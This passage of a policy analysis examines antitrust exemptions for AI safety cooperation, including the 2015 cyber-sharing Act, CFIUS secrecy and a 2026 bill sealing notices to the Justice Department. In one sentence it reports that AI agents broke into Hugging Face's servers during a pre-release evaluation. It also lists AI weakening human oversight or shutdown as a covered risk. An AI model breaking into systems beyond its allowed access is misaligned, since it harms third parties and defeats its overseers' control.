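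In September 2026 the head of the Antitrust Division, Stanley Woodward, alluded to the 2014 statement when he discussed cooperation on AI safety, and said that any leading AI developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more suspicious of the industry's motives, saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a way for large companies to keep out competitors.

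The analysis finds the 2014 statement a useful model for sharing technical warnings, but not for agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. It also points out that guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement, so it would not bind a customer who sues over a delayed model, although a court might find it persuasive. Companies that want protection from private suits need a statute.

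### The 2015 Act: an exemption without a filing

The 2015 Act goes further than any letter. Under the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, two or more private entities do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. An indicator is information that describes a threat, such as signs that someone is probing a network, a security vulnerability, or a method of defeating a security control. The U.S. Code also bars lawsuits against companies for sharing or receiving indicators as the Act allows, and requires courts to dismiss such suits promptly.

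A bank that finds a malicious program on its network can immediately send the program's signature to a rival bank, provided it first removes any customer's personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. It does not have to sign an agreement beforehand or report the exchange afterwards.

According to the U.S. Code, the exemption does not permit price fixing, dividing a market, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or competitive plans. Two AI developers could therefore probably warn each other about a jailbreak, which defeats a security control. They could not safely agree to cut off a customer they both suspected of distillation, because that might be a boycott. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence,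 says the existing definitions arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI" but that Congress should add terms for distillation attacks. A 2026 bill on AI collaboration follows the Act's approach but would add a notice to DOJ.

The Act also keeps shared information from the public. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists exemptions from federal, state, tribal and local freedom-of-information laws. Cities run many water systems, so without the U.S. Code's exemption from non-federal laws, someone planning an attack could request a utility's threat indicators under a state open-records law.

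There is good reason for this secrecy, since a current list of indicators would show attackers which of their tools defenders had already recognised. But the Act also leaves no public record of who is sharing, not even a standing description of each group. If a sharing group refused to admit a small security firm, the firm would have no notice to read or agency file to request.

### What the inspectors general measure

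The inspectors general of seven agencies, including the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice and Defense, must report jointly to Congress every two years on the sharing of cyber threat indicators. They assess whether the agencies have adequate procedures for handling the indicators, classify them properly, act on them in time and remove personal information. They also assess whether anything is obstructing the sharing. They may put secret material in a classified annex but must make the rest public.

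These questions reflect the main objection to the Act in 2015, which was that companies would pass their customers' personal data to intelligence agencies. The reports therefore cover the government's conduct and are not required to cover competition.

The Department of Homeland Security runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that passes cyber threat indicators between computers at federal agencies and private organisations. In September 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, and that use of the system was at its lowest level since 2017. Officials blamed the decline largely on one federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of security concerns. The inspector general also criticised the department for having no strategy to recruit and keep organisations that supply data.

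If one agency caused most of the 93 percent fall, the total is a poor measure of how many companies were sharing, or how much, and the fall may not mean that cooperation between companies collapsed. The total also counts only indicators that pass through the system, so it leaves out any warning that the bank in the example gives its rival directly.

For the same reason, the reports could hardly have revealed anticompetitive conduct. Suppose two software companies exchanged threat data every week, and their staff also mentioned which customers were about to change supplier. Discussing customers would fall outside the exemption and might violate the Sherman Act. But the inspectors general audit agencies, not conversations between companies, and the number of indicators would be the same whether or not the staff had discussed customers. An injured customer would need an informant or evidence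 from another lawsuit.

This gap is tolerable for threat indicators, because a list of malicious internet addresses is of little use for running a cartel, and companies benefit from a rival's warning without giving up sales. The gap would matter far more for AI developers that agreed on when to release models, because the agreement itself would restrict what customers could buy.

The inspectors general's figures also don't show how much good the exemption has done. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted American telecommunications networks. The firm reports that the FBI has praised the cooperation and that it led to information sharing with 80 other countries. Companies might have done much of this anyway under the 2014 statement, but without protection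 from private suits.

### The December 2026 expiry

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, which ended on 30 September 2025. Since then it has survived on short extensions:

- It lapsed during the government shutdown, until a law of 12 November 2025 extended it to 30 January 2026.
- After another brief lapse, a law that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 renewed it retroactively and extended it to 30 September.
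- A stopgap spending law then carried it to 11 December 2026.

The longer extension is in the House version of the annual defence policy bill. According to MeriTalk, section 1706 would renew the Act through 2035, define AI in the statute and update the procedures for federal sharing. Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its own version, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the military action against Iran and to the bill's cost. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep section 1706 in the final text.

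The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) listed the defence bill as still pending on 3 December, eight days before government funding and the Act were both due to run out. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some lawmakers feared the bill would fail for the first time in decades, and that negotiators were considering attaching it to the next stopgap. If that failed, the Act would depend on another short extension.

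A separate ten-year renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has refused to let one advance. He wants an amendment that would bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Republicans lose control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, so he will no longer be able to block a bill as chairman.

The 2015 Act has an expiry date, as the Antitrust Modernization Commission recommended for immunities, but lacks the public record that the Commission also recommended. Congress has renewed it three times as part of spending laws, and the public dispute has been about speech on social media. The inspectors general's reports don't cover whether the exemption has harmed competition, so a committee that wanted to know would find no evidence in them.

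Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, but that doubts about the Act had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups argued a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. These groups were lobbying for renewal, but they said the administration itself had described the programme as dependent on the Act.

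### Foreign investment review: secret agreements, public totals

CFIUS is a committee of federal agencies that the Treasury Department chairs. It works under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law that also provides for FEMA's voluntary agreements. It does not grant antitrust exemptions, and DOJ or the FTC can still challenge a merger that it has cleared. Its agreements with companies are a useful comparison because they deal with weaknesses in the companies' security and with what the government fears a hostile investor might do.

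Companies can file either a full notice or a shorter declaration. CFIUS reviews a notice within 45 days and may investigate for 45 more, while it assesses a declaration within 30 days. If a deal poses a security risk, CFIUS can negotiate a mitigation agreement, often called a national security agreement, or impose conditions. Once it clears the deal, the companies have a "safe harbor" from further review unless they have misled the committee or materially breached their mitigation agreement.

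CFIUS review is more confidential than any of the antitrust procedures. By law, with limited exceptions, CFIUS must keep confidential what companies tell it, including the fact that they have filed. If a deal reaches the president, the president's decision must be public. Companies may announce their own filings, and some do so to inform shareholders.

Congress receives more information about foreign investment reviews than the public does. When CFIUS finishes with a deal, it sends a certified notice or report to the leaders of both chambers, the heads of the relevant committees and the members who represent the area where the American company is based. Those members can then ask for a briefing on the deal, or on whether the companies are complying with their agreement. CFIUS also sends Congress an annual report. The classified version must mention any CFIUS recommendation that the president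 block a deal, and members can request a classified briefing. The public gets an unclassified, anonymised version, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026).

Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes that the latest public version appeared on 7 August 2026. The table compares its figures with those for 2024, summarised in Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

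| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 209 | 207 |
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Total filings | 325 | 347 |
| Visits to check compliance | 79 | 40 |

In 2025 CFIUS cleared 15 of the notified deals after signing mitigation agreements. Including abandoned deals and temporary measures, it adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25 notices, about 12 percent of the total. At the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions.

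The report also lists the kinds of promises companies had to make. Some had to limit transfers of technical information, separate their computer networks or keep certain facilities in the United States. Others had to accept a government-approved security officer or pay for independent audits. The list does not link promises to companies, so readers learn what the government asks of investors but not where a particular business is weak. An agency could describe the restrictions in AI agreements the same way, although a customer could not use such a list to find out which restriction affected it.

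### What the totals hide

The number of notices is higher than the number of deals, as CFIUS explains. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices, usually because they needed more time to consider CFIUS's terms, and filed again in 51 cases. Since 37 of the new notices arrived in the same year, the 207 notices represent about 170 separate deals.

Site visits fell by half, to about one for every six agreements and conditions. Pillsbury attributes the lower enforcement and mitigation figures partly to lapses in government funding, and adds that fewer agreements also fit the administration's policy of speeding up investment. Members of Congress could ask whether the figures fell because the agency was overstretched or because it was lenient, but readers cannot tell from the public report alone.

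The section on compliance states that "[m]any instances of noncompliance do not result in a penalty", but does not give the number of breaches of mitigation agreements. This is the most important figure for judging whether the agreements work, and CFIUS could publish it without identifying a company or a weakness.

Some omissions are harder to fault. The law requires the report to evaluate whether there is credible evidence that a country or company is pursuing a coordinated strategy to buy American companies with critical technology. The public version omits even a yes-or-no answer, because the intelligence agencies' assessment could not be meaningfully summarised without revealing classified information. It does give the number of deals involving such companies, 166, and the buyers' countries, which lets outsiders do their own analysis, though they cannot check the government's.

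Anonymity also depends on having many filings. CFIUS breaks down its filings by country and industry, and some categories contain a single case. In 2025, only one declaration came from an Estonian investor, and only one concerned a vegetable and melon farming business. Anyone who had read about such a purchase in the trade press might guess who had filed. This is a minor problem with 347 filings, but it would be serious with only a handful of leading AI developers, because an annual total that rose from zero to one could reveal an emergency just as a public filing could.

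### Congress as the reader

Reports to Congress have advantages over publication when the subject is dangerous. Members can hear the details in closed session, question officials and ask for documents. Unlike customers, they can also cut an agency's budget, rewrite the exemption or let it expire. They do not depend on the agency for their jobs, and some belong to the party opposed to the president.

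CFIUS sends its reports on individual deals to a limited group of members of Congress, who rely on a few staff with security clearances. Those staff also cover many other subjects, and they may all lack the technical knowledge to question an agency's account of an AI test. The members from the company's own district may be the most interested readers, but they have reason to sympathize with a large local employer. The group may not include anyone who represents the customers harmed by an agreement.

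Members who do find a problem can say little about it in public. Section 721 holds them and their staff to the same confidentiality rules as CFIUS, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) describes the separate restrictions on classified information. The Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But a chamber can discipline its members, and an agency would be reluctant to brief a member who had disclosed secrets. A senator who learned in a closed briefing that two AI developers had used a safety agreement to hold back a competitor could press DOJ to investigate, but could not safely tell the competitor.

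Who can read a report also depends on its classification. A 2022 law generally requires agencies to submit their congressionally mandated reports for online publication, leaving out what FOIA exempts. An agency avoids this if it classifies the whole report. FAS's *Report on Disclosures to the Media is Classified* describes how the National Security Agency did so with a report on officials' authorised disclosures of classified information to the press. Congress can discourage this by specifying what the public version must contain, as it did for CFIUS, whose law lists the figures on filings, withdrawals and response times that the committee has to publish.

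For AI agreements, Congress could require figures that bear on competition, such as how many firms were refused entry to an agreement, how many complaints the agency received, and how many agreements it ended or changed. Where the numbers were small, the reports would have to combine several years. Delaying a report would harm customers less than leaving out the parties' names. A deal that CFIUS cleared in January 2025 first entered its public totals about 19 months later, within the four years a plaintiff has to bring an antitrust suit. A customer who learned of an AI agreement after a similar delay could still sue if the report named the parties.

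## The 2026 AI collaboration bill: a sealed notice to the Justice Department

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would exempt AI safety agreements from antitrust law. AI developers could agree to delay a model if they first described the danger in a notice to the Justice Department, which would have to keep the notice from the public. Congress would receive no regular reports under the bill, though it does receive them on cyber threat sharing and foreign investment. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 9914. The sponsors modelled the bill on the 2015 cyber law and took several definitions from that law.

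### Six risks and a test of purpose

The exemption applies only to cooperation against certain dangers. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six "covered" risks. They are the potential for an AI system to:

- be stolen, distilled, weaponised or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by a company that one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens national security
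- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health
- substantially weaken people's ability to oversee it, contain it or shut it down
- improve itself or other AI systems in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
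- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms, or that benefits one of the four countries

The list leaves out many ordinary harms, so two companies that delayed a chatbot because it worsened teenagers' eating disorders would get no protection. The list also does not cover every case of distillation. If an American start-up copied a model, its rivals would have to show that the copying created a substantial risk of one of the listed harms.

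Within the subjects it covers, though, the list is broad, because "potential" sets no minimum probability and the companies need not have tested for the danger. Most leading models could arguably help with a cyber attack, so the main limit is the purpose requirement. The companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, meaning no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve any other purpose.

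### Warnings need no notice, but delays do

The bill treats two kinds of cooperation separately. Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without notifying anyone, if they do so in good faith and solely for that purpose. An engineer who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models could call her counterparts the same afternoon. This would solve the problem Schnabel and Crane see in the research venture law, whose notification procedure starts from a written agreement.

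"Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another a team of engineers or a large amount of computing power without leaving a record with any agency. Recipients must use what they receive for security and have "reasonable internal controls" on other uses. A company that passed a warning about a rival's unreleased model to its sales team would lose its protection, while the company that sent the warning would apparently keep its own. This part of the exemption does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information.

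The second kind of cooperation the bill allows is an agreement among companies to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. Before they begin, the companies must send the Assistant Attorney General who heads DOJ's Antitrust Division a written notice that states the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

This covers far more than a postponed launch. Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The bill would also let companies jointly stop training a model. Because it mentions limits on "use", it might let them cut off a customer they all suspected of distilling their models for a Chinese developer. The ban on boycotts would not prevent this, because the list of forbidden conduct applies only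 to exchanges of information and assistance.

The bill omits the list because a coordinated delay resembles the conduct on it, and including it would have cancelled much of the exemption. Without the list, the test of purpose has to exclude every unrelated term. If three developers delayed their new models and also promised not to cut the price of their old ones, the exemption should not cover the promise, because it would do nothing for security. The bill leaves open whether the companies would lose protection for the promise alone or for the whole agreement.

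### What the notice contains

Companies that file under this bill would have to describe the danger in detail, whereas a research venture can describe itself to DOJ in a sentence. That detail would make their notice more useful to DOJ but more harmful if it leaked. If the danger were a new way to get a model to design a toxin, an accurate notice might contain what Bostrom calls a data hazard.

The companies would not have to send DOJ their agreement, their test results or an estimate of how the delay would affect customers. They also would not have to tell DOJ when the delay ended. They would probably have to file again to extend it, since an extension is a further delay.

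DOJ would have to withhold the notice "without discretion". The bill expressly cites FOIA's Exemption 3, so a court would almost certainly uphold DOJ's refusal to release the notice. The ban on disclosure also covers anything DOJ derived from the notice that would reveal its substance. It applies equally to all five layers of the filing, so the companies' names would be as secret as the method for designing the toxin.

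A count of the notices would probably not reveal the contents of any of them. But the bill lets DOJ use what it receives "solely" for injunction proceedings, so a cautious official might conclude that it forbids publishing even an annual total.

Several things that other exemption laws provide are missing:

- **A public list of parties.** MLCommons has to name its members in the Federal Register, but nobody would publish the names of companies that agreed to hold back a product.
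- **A waiting period.** Shipping agreements normally take effect after about 45 days. AI companies could file at nine in the morning and begin their delay at ten.
- **A report to Congress.** Neither DOJ nor an inspector general would have to report how many delays companies had notified or what became of them.
- **A date for release.** The notice would stay secret after the companies had fixed the danger, and even after everyone knew about it.
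- **An expiry date.** The exemption would be permanent, contrary to the Antitrust Modernization Commission's advice, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

The lack of a waiting period is the easiest to defend, because an agreement that takes effect in 45 days is useless if a rival plans to release a dangerous model tomorrow. But DOJ could review a delay after it had started, and the bill neither sets a deadline for that review nor requires DOJ to acknowledge the notice. The permanent secrecy is harder to justify, because a jailbreak is no longer dangerous once every developer has fixed it.

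Because the bill requires the notice to name a specific risk, companies that signed a standing agreement before any test had failed would probably have to file when they activated it. DOJ would therefore receive notices mainly in emergencies. The public could not draw conclusions from the timing, but a spy or hacker with access to DOJ's files could, and could also read the descriptions of the dangers. The bill has no rules on how DOJ must store the notices.

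### The June amendment had a different test for injunctions

A month before the bill, Latta proposed a similar exemption as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) separates warnings from delays in the same way, with the same burden of proof and almost the same ban on disclosure. It differs from the later bill in who receives the notice and when the government can intervene.

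| | Latta's June amendment | July Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the notice | Attorney General and FTC | Head of DOJ's Antitrust Division |
| Who can seek an injunction under the exemption's own provision | Attorney General or FTC | Attorney General |
| Grounds | The agency determines that the companies are not acting in good faith or are "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | The companies fail to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or the Attorney General shows that their actions are reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall |
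| Effect of the agency's determination | The companies lose the exemption | None, because a court decides |
| Public access to the notice | None | None |

The June amendment would have let the government stop a sincere safety agreement that did too much harm to competition, but the July bill would not. Suppose the three largest developers found a real biological danger and agreed to withhold their best models for two years, although six months would have been enough to fix it. Under the June amendment, the FTC could have called the extra 18 months unreasonable. Under the July bill, the companies would have to prove to a court that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. If they succeeded, DOJ could stop the delay only by showing that it was likely to make the world less safe. An excessive delay might be evidence of another purpose, but companies can be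 both sincere and overcautious. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act handles this better, because the Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose.

The July test addresses a danger that the June text does not mention. Developers might delay a model that finds software flaws while a foreign competitor releases an equally capable one. Hospitals and banks would then face new attacks without the tool that could have found the flaws first. DOJ could ask a court to end such a delay, but it would need to compare the risks of releasing and withholding the model. Antitrust lawyers are not trained to do that, and the bill gives them no technical adviser.

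The June amendment had a serious weakness too, because an agency could remove the exemption by its own determination. Companies therefore could not rely on it, and an administration that disliked an AI company could have used the power as a threat. The July bill improves on this by leaving the decision to judges, but it drops harm to competition as a ground for intervening. Congress could have kept that ground and let a court apply it.

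The July bill also narrows the exemption slightly by defining the risks more strictly than the June text. It drops "national economic security", a phrase that could cover a great deal, from the definition of harm to critical infrastructure. It also requires a "substantial" rather than a "reasonable" risk before self-improving AI qualifies.

### Who in government could read the notice

The clause that limits use of the notice to injunctions seems intended to reassure companies that DOJ will not use their candour against them. Read literally, it would stop DOJ from using a notice in a criminal prosecution. It would also stop DOJ from using one to recover money that the federal government, as a buyer of AI services, lost because of a delay. DOJ could still rely on evidence from other sources.

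The clause is less clear about sharing the notice with the rest of the government. Congress is not "the public", and FOIA does not allow agencies to withhold records from it. But giving a notice to a committee reviewing the exemption is not using it for injunction proceedings. An official who did not want to share it could cite the word "solely", and the committee might spend months negotiating or have to issue a subpoena. The Shipping Act and the law on CFIUS avoid this dispute by providing for disclosure to Congress.

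The exemption would limit what the FTC could do, but the FTC would receive no notice. The bill takes its definition of the antitrust laws from the 2015 cyber law, and that definition includes the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition. The FTC could demand documents from the companies in its own investigation, but it would first have to know that there was something to investigate.

State attorneys general would have similar trouble. The borrowed definition also covers state antitrust laws to the extent they are consistent with federal law, but the bill clarifies little by adding that they are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". The Clayton Act requires the US Attorney General to share relevant investigative files with a state attorney general on request, but only as far as the law permits, and the limit on use would probably prevent this. That would be a loss because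 state attorneys general do not answer to the president, so they would be the public officials most willing to question a delay that an administration had encouraged.

### Suing over an agreement nobody has announced

The bill preserves private lawsuits over conduct that the exemption does not cover. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company relying on it must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk. The 2015 cyber law, by contrast, requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over protected sharing. A customer who sued over a delayed AI model could probably keep the case going long enough to demand internal emails and test reports.

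The notice could become important evidence in a private lawsuit. To claim the exemption, the companies would have to prove that they filed the notice, and a judge would want to read it. If it described a biological danger while the executives' emails discussed a competitor's launch date, the customer would have a strong case. It is also unclear how the limit on use would apply, because a private lawsuit is not a DOJ injunction proceeding. A court would probably hold that the limit binds the government and not the companies, since otherwise they could not use their own notice to defend themselves. The judge could let the lawyers read it under a protective order and keep the dangerous passages out of the public record.

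All this depends on someone suing. A software firm that builds its product on another company's model might lose sales during a six-month delay and never suspect an agreement. It might learn of one from a leak, an employee, a DOJ court case or the companies themselves, since the bill does not stop them from announcing it. But if DOJ decided that the agreement was acceptable, or never read the notice carefully, the firm would have no official source of information.

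Some invented figures illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a delay costs customers $200 million, which a court would triple to $600 million. Suppose the chance that customers sue is 90 percent if the names and restrictions are public and 10 percent if the notice stays sealed. A sincere group of companies has a 10 percent chance of failing to prove its purpose, and a group that used safety as a pretext has an 80 percent chance. The table multiplies these figures to give the damages each group should expect to pay. The last column assumes that customers could recover only their actual loss, as in a suit against a notified research venture.

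| | Sealed notice, triple damages | Public notice, triple damages | Public notice, actual damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere group | $6 million | $54 million | $18 million |
| Group with a pretext | $48 million | $432 million | $144 million |

With a sealed notice, the group with a pretext expects to pay $48 million, less than the $54 million a sincere group would expect to pay if its agreement were public. Secrecy therefore protects companies from liability as well as the public from dangerous information. Sincere companies may need some relief from triple damages before they will cooperate, but Congress could provide it directly. In this example, if the names and restrictions were public, limiting damages to the actual loss would reduce the sincere group's expected payment from $54 million to $18 million. Both groups would still expect to pay three times as much as under the seal: $18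 million instead of $6 million for the sincere group, and $144 million instead of $48 million for the group with a pretext.

The result depends on publication making a lawsuit much more likely. If customers would find out about most delays anyway, because a handful of companies cannot keep such a secret for long, the seal would have less effect on liability and would do less to keep attackers from learning that an agreement existed.

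### Schnabel and Crane's case for the bill

Schnabel and Crane, in Just Security, describe AI safety as a collective-action problem. Each company might prefer to test its models for longer, but none wants to wait while its competitors release theirs. A recent executive order asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release, though earlier reports had suggested 90. A company that offered 90 days alone would give its rivals a 60-day advantage. If all of them offered 90, none would be at a disadvantage, but a court might treat their agreement as a restriction on output.

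They argue that companies might also agree to let the government evaluate models earlier in development. During an evaluation in July 2026, before any release, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check just before release would come too late to prevent such an incident.

Time matters to the argument because other developers catch up quickly. Schnabel and Crane cite an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that models anyone can download took 6–10 months to match the cyber abilities of the best closed models in 2025, and 4–7 months in mid-2026. A coordinated limited release would give defenders more time to repair their software.

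Schnabel and Crane welcome the idea of new guidance from DOJ and the FTC but consider it insufficient because it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. In late 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with even less guidance. In the cyber case, 20 months passed between the agencies' 2014 statement and the 2015 Act, and Schnabel and Crane think AI is developing too fast to wait that long again.

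How much antitrust law deters companies is harder to establish. Schnabel and Crane rely partly on what AI company employees have said at off-the-record meetings, which outsiders cannot check. They acknowledge that rivalry between the companies also limits cooperation. OpenAI's Lehane saw no need for a waiver, but he was speaking of safety talks. Felstead's separate analysis supports Schnabel and Crane on signed agreements to delay a product.

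Schnabel and Crane conclude that the burden of proof, the internal controls, the notice and DOJ's power to seek injunctions make it "highly unlikely" that companies could abuse the exemption. This is too confident, because the burden of proof only matters once someone has sued, and DOJ would be the only outsider sure to know there was anything to sue over. They list the notice as a safeguard but do not mention that the public could never see it, so they offer no defence of the secrecy. Their argument for speed supports letting a delay begin at once, but it has no bearing on whether customers should learn of the delay a year later.

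They also point out that the bill would protect small developers as well as members of the Frontier Model Forum. This would help a start-up that joined an agreement, but not one that the largest developers left out, which might never learn that the agreement existed. Schnabel and Crane helped shape the bill, and their institute has endorsed it.

### Objections to an exemption are not objections to secrecy

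Most public criticism has concerned whether AI companies should have any exemption, and much of it responded to Amodei's request in September rather than to the bill. FTC chairman Ferguson, speaking at Georgetown University a few days after Amodei's essay, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers that would keep out new competitors. He did not name Anthropic, and The Indian Express reported that he was giving his personal opinion.

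Two former officials argued that existing law is enough. Mondaq quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, as saying that current law can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, former head of DOJ's Antitrust Division, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. He argued that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

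Kanter's argument is convincing for warnings about jailbreaks, which resemble the cyber warnings that DOJ and the FTC approved in 2014. If he is right about those, the first half of the bill would do little more than reassure lawyers. His argument is less convincing for delays. A court might hold a contract to withhold products illegal *per se*, and it is unclear whether Kanter would count such a contract as legitimate collaboration. He could reply that each company should refuse to release a dangerous model. Khan's position implies the same, since product law applies to each company separately. Schnabel and Crane answer that a company that waits alone loses ground to a competitor that doesn't, and that the competitor's model can do just as much harm.

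Others doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", although it also proposes a way to structure safety talks. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with those he was criticising, objected to rules "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, citing The Hill, reports that lawmakers also have doubts and describes fears that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

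These critics may have been thinking of a larger exemption than the bill's. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The bill lets companies cooperate only for certain purposes, but it covers development and training, so a slowdown for one of those purposes could qualify.

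None of these objections is about the sealed notice. Someone could accept everything Schnabel and Crane say about delays and still want DOJ to publish the parties and the restrictions, since doing so would leave the exemption intact. An opponent of any exemption could agree that, if Congress passed one, nobody should publish the method for designing a toxin. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the rollout of AI as ordinary cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection, but not who should be able to see the agreement.

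Secrecy strengthens some of the objections. Ferguson and Gomez fear that large companies will use an exemption to keep out challengers. The challengers are best placed to notice this, but if they cannot see the agreement, DOJ has to notice instead. Secrecy does not affect Khan's and Kanter's objection that an exemption is unnecessary, which would apply equally if every notice were public.

### The bill's status in December 2026

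The bill had not become law by early December. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), recorded only the bill's introduction in the Senate on 23 July. The sponsors had a better chance of passing the exemption through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades, but reports differ on whether that bill ever included it.

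Latta proposed his amendment in June, and the House passed its defence bill on 22 July. He helped introduce the separate bill the next day, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the House had not adopted his amendment. In the Senate, an amendment in the Congressional Record would have added a section called "Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and AI Security Risks". The headline of Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, implies that the attempt failed, but the article begins by reporting that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year.

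Both could be true if negotiators had agreed to include the exemption in a draft and later removed it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the full Senate had still not begun to debate its defence bill, so it cannot have adopted the exemption in the summer.

Nothing published by early December shows the exemption in the final version. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had agreed to attach three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and that the text could appear within days. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, is also Banks's. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) also describe a push to add chip controls in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither article mentions an antitrust exemption, but their discussion of the defence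 bill is mainly about Nvidia and China, so the omission is weak evidence that the exemption was left out.

If the exemption is not in the final text, the sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress, since unpassed bills lapse on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Schiff and Whitesides will be in the majority and Banks and Latta in the minority. Whitesides co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety that has more than two dozen members from both parties.

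A new version would have to compete with proposals that require more disclosure. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a separate AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Self-improving AI is also one of the six risks in the collaboration bill. If both bills became law as they stand, a developer might have to disclose its work on self-improving AI under Trahan's bill, while the collaboration bill would require DOJ to keep secret an agreement to slow that work.

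## The 2011–2012 bird flu papers: an attempt to redact dangerous findings

The collaboration bill would keep an AI company's whole notice secret even if only one paragraph of it were dangerous. Redaction is a narrower remedy, because an agency can still publish the rest. In December 2011 the US government asked two journals to leave the dangerous details out of two bird flu papers, and said it would find a way to give those details to scientists who needed them. By the following spring it had not found one. It dropped the request, and both papers appeared in full.

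### Two papers and an advisory board

H5N1 bird flu spreads easily among birds and rarely infects people, but it often kills those it does infect. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, although doctors may have missed milder cases. Scientists did not know whether the virus could evolve to pass easily from person to person, so the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid for studies to find out.

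Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Ron Fouchier led another at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Working separately and using different methods, both groups produced viruses that passed through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a stand-in for people. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the animals, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. The main dispute came to be over how deadly Fouchier's virus was.

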